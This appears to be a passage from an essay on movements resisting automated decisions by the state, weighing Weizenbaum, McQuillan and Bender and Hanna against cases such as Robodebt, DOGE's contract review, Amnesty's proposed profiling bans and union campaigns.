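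Some of Weizenbaum's arguments depended on computers staying limited. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), he thought that no program could understand language in general, because everyday speech depends so heavily on context. He also expected that speech recognition might be too expensive even for a large hospital, according to *And finally …*, lecture slides from the University of St Andrews. But his central objection did not depend on such limits. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum quoted his own statement that he could see "no way to put a bound" on a computer's intelligence. He thought this intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer does not grow up and live as a person does. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his distinction between deciding, which is a calculation that can be programmed, and choosing, which requires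 judgement.

Later writers based the argument on power rather than wisdom. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin coined the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce racial inequality while appearing more objective than the open discrimination of the past. Benjamin calls for "abolitionist tools", an idea borrowed from people who want to abolish prisons by building institutions that make them unnecessary. She compares two responses to cash bail. Promise, a start-up, offered software for monitoring people after their release. Appolition, an app, rounded up its users' purchases and put the spare change towards bail for people in jail. Benjamin prefers Appolition, which is also automated, so her abolitionism is about whom a technology serves.

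In *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Katz (2017) argues that fixing automated systems leaves existing power in place. He says that people who call for an "unbiased" AI judge assume the harm comes from one decision in an otherwise fine system. He draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who describes how policies on immigration, housing and child welfare combine to bring certain groups to the attention of the police. Even with a perfectly fair sentencing score, courts would still be sentencing the defendants whom those policies had singled out.

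For McQuillan, AI is mainly an "upgrade to the existing bureaucratic order". Stürmer and Carrigan (2023) quote this line in their review of his book *Resisting AI* and praise his explanations of machine learning. They find his link between AI and fascism more tenuous, since most of it repeats twentieth-century criticism of bureaucracy. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard "AI" as a marketing term for a jumble of unrelated technologies. They want people to ask what exactly a product automates, who benefits and who is harmed. They recommend ridicule and refusal as well as union organising and regulation.

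### Where does automation begin?

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme suggests that automation isn't much safer when it doesn't sort people by statistics. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a simple calculation, with no machine learning, to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

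Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits for the other half. She earns 13 × A$1,500 = A$19,500 over the year, which averages A$750 a fortnight. The system would record that A$750 as undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits, and would issue a demand for repayment unless she could produce old payslips. A Royal Commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had agreed in 2020 to refund A$721 million.

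State pensions are automated too. A computer checks dates of birth and contribution records and pays millions of people every month, and hardly anyone wants an official to consider each pensioner's character instead. A movement against all automation would have to oppose this system. Narrowing its target to statistical prediction would exclude Robodebt, which didn't rely on it. The better target is the power to impose losses on thousands of people before anybody has heard their side, which Robodebt and the Dutch fraud algorithm had in common.

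This narrower target weakens the case for wholesale resistance, because rules can limit that power. But Robodebt shows that rules may do little against a determined government. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the calculation was inconsistent with the law, but the scheme went ahead anyway and ran until a legal challenge in 2019 stopped it.

McQuillan's newer argument is about scale. His essay *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, in Scottish Left Review, points to the electricity, water and minerals that large models consume, and to the 175 billion values inside ChatGPT. His alternative, "decomputing", includes refusing to depend on large-scale infrastructure. This argument hardly applies to risk scores, because a government that closed every data centre could still rank its welfare applicants. The first version of Allegheny County's model had little more than 100 weights, which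 any laptop can handle, and Burgess scored Illinois prisoners in the 1920s without a computer.

### Have human officials done better?

People who resist automation need some reason to prefer decisions made by people, even if they don't believe that officials are fair. Human decision-makers have a poor record. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared American immigration judges who heard similar asylum cases. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. In the Windrush scandal, British officials denied work, housing and medical care, without using a risk score, to people who had lived in the country legally for decades.

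McQuillan accepts much of this. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, he says that "bureaucratic cruelty" used data to track immigrants and cut off welfare payments long before the second Trump administration. The old bureaucracy's failures don't refute him, because he doesn't propose to hand decisions back to it. But they make his project much larger, because he has to replace the bureaucracy as well as its software.

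In the same essay, McQuillan objects to a government review by language model because such a model "literally understands nothing". The review also suggests a better argument, which he does not make, about how many people a decision needs. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, set out to review all 76,000 contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. Its staff used a language model tool that was ready by the second day. The tool's instructions listed contracts for diversity programmes as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them.

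At an hour per contract, a human review would take 76,000 hours, or about 475 people working full time for a month. Some of those people would know what the contracts were for, and any of them could object, delay, resign or call a journalist. With the model, a handful of people could do the whole job. An agency could review people, such as welfare recipients or visa holders, in the same way. This is the strongest version of the claim about power, and it assumes only that human review needs many officials and that they can refuse, not that they are wiser or kinder than machines.

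The same friction slows down help. If 475 officials have to approve emergency payments after a flood, families go hungry while they wait. So the argument supports requiring officials to approve detentions, deportations and benefit cuts, but not pension payments.

### Who gains, and does refusal just move the work?

The claim that the powerful collect most of the gains is true of some tools and false of others. More than nine tenths of the estimated annual benefit of a bail score for New York was a saving to the public budget. The rest went to people spared jail, although the calculation assigned a very low dollar value to their freedom. Students received a much larger share of the savings from the college-placement algorithm. Predicting a better target with the health-care score would direct more help to Black patients, even though the same company would still own the product. Who gains depends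 on what the tool predicts and what happens to the people it flags. The owner usually decides both, as McQuillan argues, but regulators and bad publicity can change those decisions.

The oldest objection to resisting automation is that it only sends the work elsewhere. During the Luddite uprising, the economist David Ricardo sympathised with the workers but warned that if they stopped the machines, they would lose all their jobs to competitors abroad instead of only some. Noble replies that this trade-off no longer holds, because when workers accept new equipment to keep a firm competitive, the firm often moves anyway and takes the equipment with it.

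Noble supports this with Canada's unemployment rate, which rose from an average of 2.7 percent in the 1940s to 9.3 percent in the 1980s and about 11 percent in the early 1990s. He blamed information technology and expected worse. By 2022, after three more decades of computing, the rate had fallen to about 5 percent. His forecast was wrong about the number of jobs, but the unemployment rate doesn't measure pay or job security, which he also complained about.

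Ricardo's warning has less force when the work is judging people. Welfare offices don't compete with each other, so if Amsterdam refuses to score its applicants, Rotterdam will not score them instead. But police officers in cities that ban face recognition have asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Refusal has the least effect when it comes from developers. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract expire, but Palantir reportedly took over the work.

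Weizenbaum called the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" a "thoroughly immoral position", and wanted each computer scientist to decide personally what to work on. A scientist may well have a duty to refuse harmful work that others will do anyway, but that refusal won't protect the people the system judges. A public body that refuses to use a score does protect them, because the public body makes the decisions about them.

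Weizenbaum also feared that societies could not give up large computer systems once they depended on them. Rough Type's *Eliza’s world* quotes his view that bringing computers into some human activities "may constitute an irreversible commitment". He may be right about banking or air traffic control, but he is too pessimistic about scoring tools, since Johnson and colleagues found many that organisations had abandoned.

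### What would replace the tools?

McQuillan's main proposal is to form workers' councils and people's councils. They could grow out of union branches, parent-teacher associations or activist groups, and would decide by direct democracy whether a technology is acceptable. He suggests they use questions from Andrea Vetter's "Matrix of Convivial Technologies", such as how a tool affects relations between people. Members would draw on knowledge from doing the work or living with the results, which a system's designers seldom have.

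His examples come from factories. In the 1970s, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer, drew up a plan to make kidney dialysis machines, wind turbines and hybrid vehicles instead, but management rejected it. When a hedge fund tried to close the GKN axle factory in Florence, the workers occupied it and raised money from the public to make cargo bikes and solar panels. These cases show that workers can design serious alternatives, but they reveal little about how a council would decide which child is in danger or who should wait in jail for trial.

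Suppose a welfare office receives 500 applications a week and each takes 15 minutes to judge, or 125 hours in total. A council that meets for three hours a week could judge only 12 of them. The council can set policy, but someone or something else has to apply it to the other 488 applications.

The other ways of deciding also have drawbacks. Caseworkers have biases and need pay and training, a short published rule treats unlike cases alike, and a lottery suits only scarce goods. Paying everyone avoids judging anyone, but if 20 of the 100 families in a district are poor, paying all 100 costs five times as much, unless taxes recover some of the money from the other 80. That may be worth the money for child benefit or school meals, but it isn't an option for bail or child protection, which require decisions about particular people.

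A council might also vote to keep the tool, just as the British panel on biometrics stopped short of a permanent ban. McQuillan would then have to choose between direct democracy and resistance to AI. He once left more room for such a vote. In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid*, McQuillan (2021) proposed that councils could reclaim machine learning for better purposes, but by 2025 he was describing them as a way to "collectivize the refusal of AI". A council that exists to refuse AI is a legitimate campaign group, but it cannot claim to speak for everyone affected.

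Stürmer and Carrigan similarly found the alternatives in the closing chapters of *Resisting AI* "nebulous" and the book's ultimate advice to be simply "Don't do it". They allow that this advice might be right, but wish McQuillan had considered whether the technology could help people share resources fairly or coordinate without a central authority.

### What has progress overtaken?

Several of these writers mixed the argument that AI gives the wrong people too much power with the argument that it doesn't work. By 2026 the second argument had become much less convincing.

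| Claim | Does it depend on AI working badly? | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No program can handle everyday language in general | Yes | Overtaken |
| Speech recognition will cost too much for ordinary use | Yes | Overtaken |
| AI produces "fake knowledge", even when it seems right | Yes | Overtaken |
| The promises made for AI are mostly hype | Yes | Overtaken for language, mathematics and programming, but not for many scores that forecast behaviour |
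| Nobody answers for what a machine decides | No | True or false depending on the law and the agency |
| Automation lets fewer people exercise more power | No | Stronger as the tools improve |
| Some judgements should be left to people | No | A moral claim that accuracy cannot settle |

McQuillan called all of AI's output "fake knowledge". But models now prove new theorems that proof-checking software confirms, and write large programs that run. A correct proof is knowledge, whatever produced it. These results also count against Bender and Hanna's scepticism about language models and Katz's complaint that companies had created a false impression of machines surpassing people.

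AI's progress in mathematics does not make every score more accurate, though. A proof contains everything needed to check it, but whether a defendant gets to a hearing can depend on things that are not in the file, such as a late bus. The scores that courts use are still simple tools with modest accuracy. A vendor may use the achievements of language models to sell a formula that adds up nine factors, so Bender and Hanna's advice to ask what a product automates is still useful to an agency that is buying one.

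The DOGE tool shows why critics should separate objections to a system's errors from objections to the power of the people who direct it. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the tool had processed only the opening part of each contract and had produced made-up values for some contracts. A better model would process every page and give the right values, which would answer a critic who had objected only to the errors. But it would also identify the diversity contracts more reliably, and the people who wrote the instructions would have as much power as before.

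### A narrower claim about the state

Amnesty International and other human rights groups demand something more limited. They say states should not use AI to profile people, especially to decide whom to police or investigate. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), its report on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Amnesty called for a ban on using nationality or ethnicity in risk scores used to look for fraud or crime. In 2024 it joined a coalition of French groups in asking France's highest administrative court to stop the use of a score that ranks benefit recipients by their risk of overpayment. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty's British section called for a ban on predictive policing.

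This position avoids several weaknesses of wholesale resistance. It does not oppose pensions, translation software or medical scans, and it does not require a new form of democracy. There is also a clear reason to single out the state. Customers can sometimes switch banks, but nobody can choose another police force or benefits agency, and only the state can lock people up. When a government stops profiling people, the practice also ends, because no competitor will take over the work.

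The claim is limited by the words "state", "AI" and "profile". A rule that covers only the state would miss SCHUFA, a private company, even though a family can lose its home because of a bad credit score. Robodebt was not AI in any ordinary sense, so a rule against profiling by AI would have missed one of the worst cases on record. "Profile" could also cover too much, because a strict ban would forbid both fraud scores and de Zwart's proposed algorithm for finding people who are missing out on welfare. The claim is strongest when it covers any automated method, but only decisions to investigate, punish or withhold. It would then still allow scores that allocate help, which have the best evidence of benefit.

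### Who is resisting, and what does the public want?

Organised resistance in 2025 and 2026 was broad, but little of it rejected automation as a whole. *The AI Resist List*, a guide for would-be activists, sorts movements around the world by which of nine "pillars" of the industry they pressure. The list is a self-described sample, so its length does not measure the movement's strength. Activists are also divided. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of a public meeting in London, Galanos (2025) describes critics who alternate between taking part in order to reshape the technology and dismissing it altogether.

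Unions have mostly fought over jobs and creative work. American video game performers ended an eleven-month strike in July 2025 after winning rules on digital copies of their voices and bodies. In February 2025, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that restricts automation in ports. California's unions addressed automated decisions more directly when they backed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have forbidden employers to rely solely on software to discipline or fire people. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Even this bill would have let employers keep using the software, as long as a human made the decision.

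Professional refusal has been most visible in universities. In June 2025, academics in the Netherlands published an open letter against the uncritical adoption of AI in higher education. Slides from the University of Edinburgh (2025) quote a similar statement by the Climate Justice Universities Union, which sees "displacement AI" as speeding up the commercialisation of universities. The slides also describe workshops on small-scale power generation, reused smartphones and very small websites, which come close to decomputing in practice. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (McQuillan, 2026) presents decomputing as a way to reduce harm now while building something better.

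Local opposition to data centres may have had the largest material effect. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Many of the residents objected to electricity bills, water use and noise, and would presumably have opposed an aluminium smelter for the same reasons, though McQuillan sees their opposition as resistance to AI itself. The clearest victory over a tool used to judge people was Milwaukee's ban on police face recognition, and the residents who won it had asked only for that ban.

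People who tell pollsters they worry about AI do not necessarily oppose automated decisions. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited. That question covers chatbots, job losses and fake videos as well as risk scores.

People give more varied answers when asked about particular decisions. In 2018, 56 percent of Americans told Pew it was unacceptable to use a risk score for people up for parole. In 2023, 71 percent opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision, but only 41 percent opposed using it to review applications. People seem to object much more to software that decides than to software that assists, although the evidence on human oversight suggests that the difference between the two can be small in practice.

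In the 2025 survey, about seven in ten Americans also said AI should play at least a small part in looking for fraud in benefit claims, a use that Amnesty is fighting in France. That figure includes people who want AI to play only a small part, and most respondents were probably not claimants. They may also wrongly believe that claimants would accept such a system, the same mistake that Dong and colleagues found.
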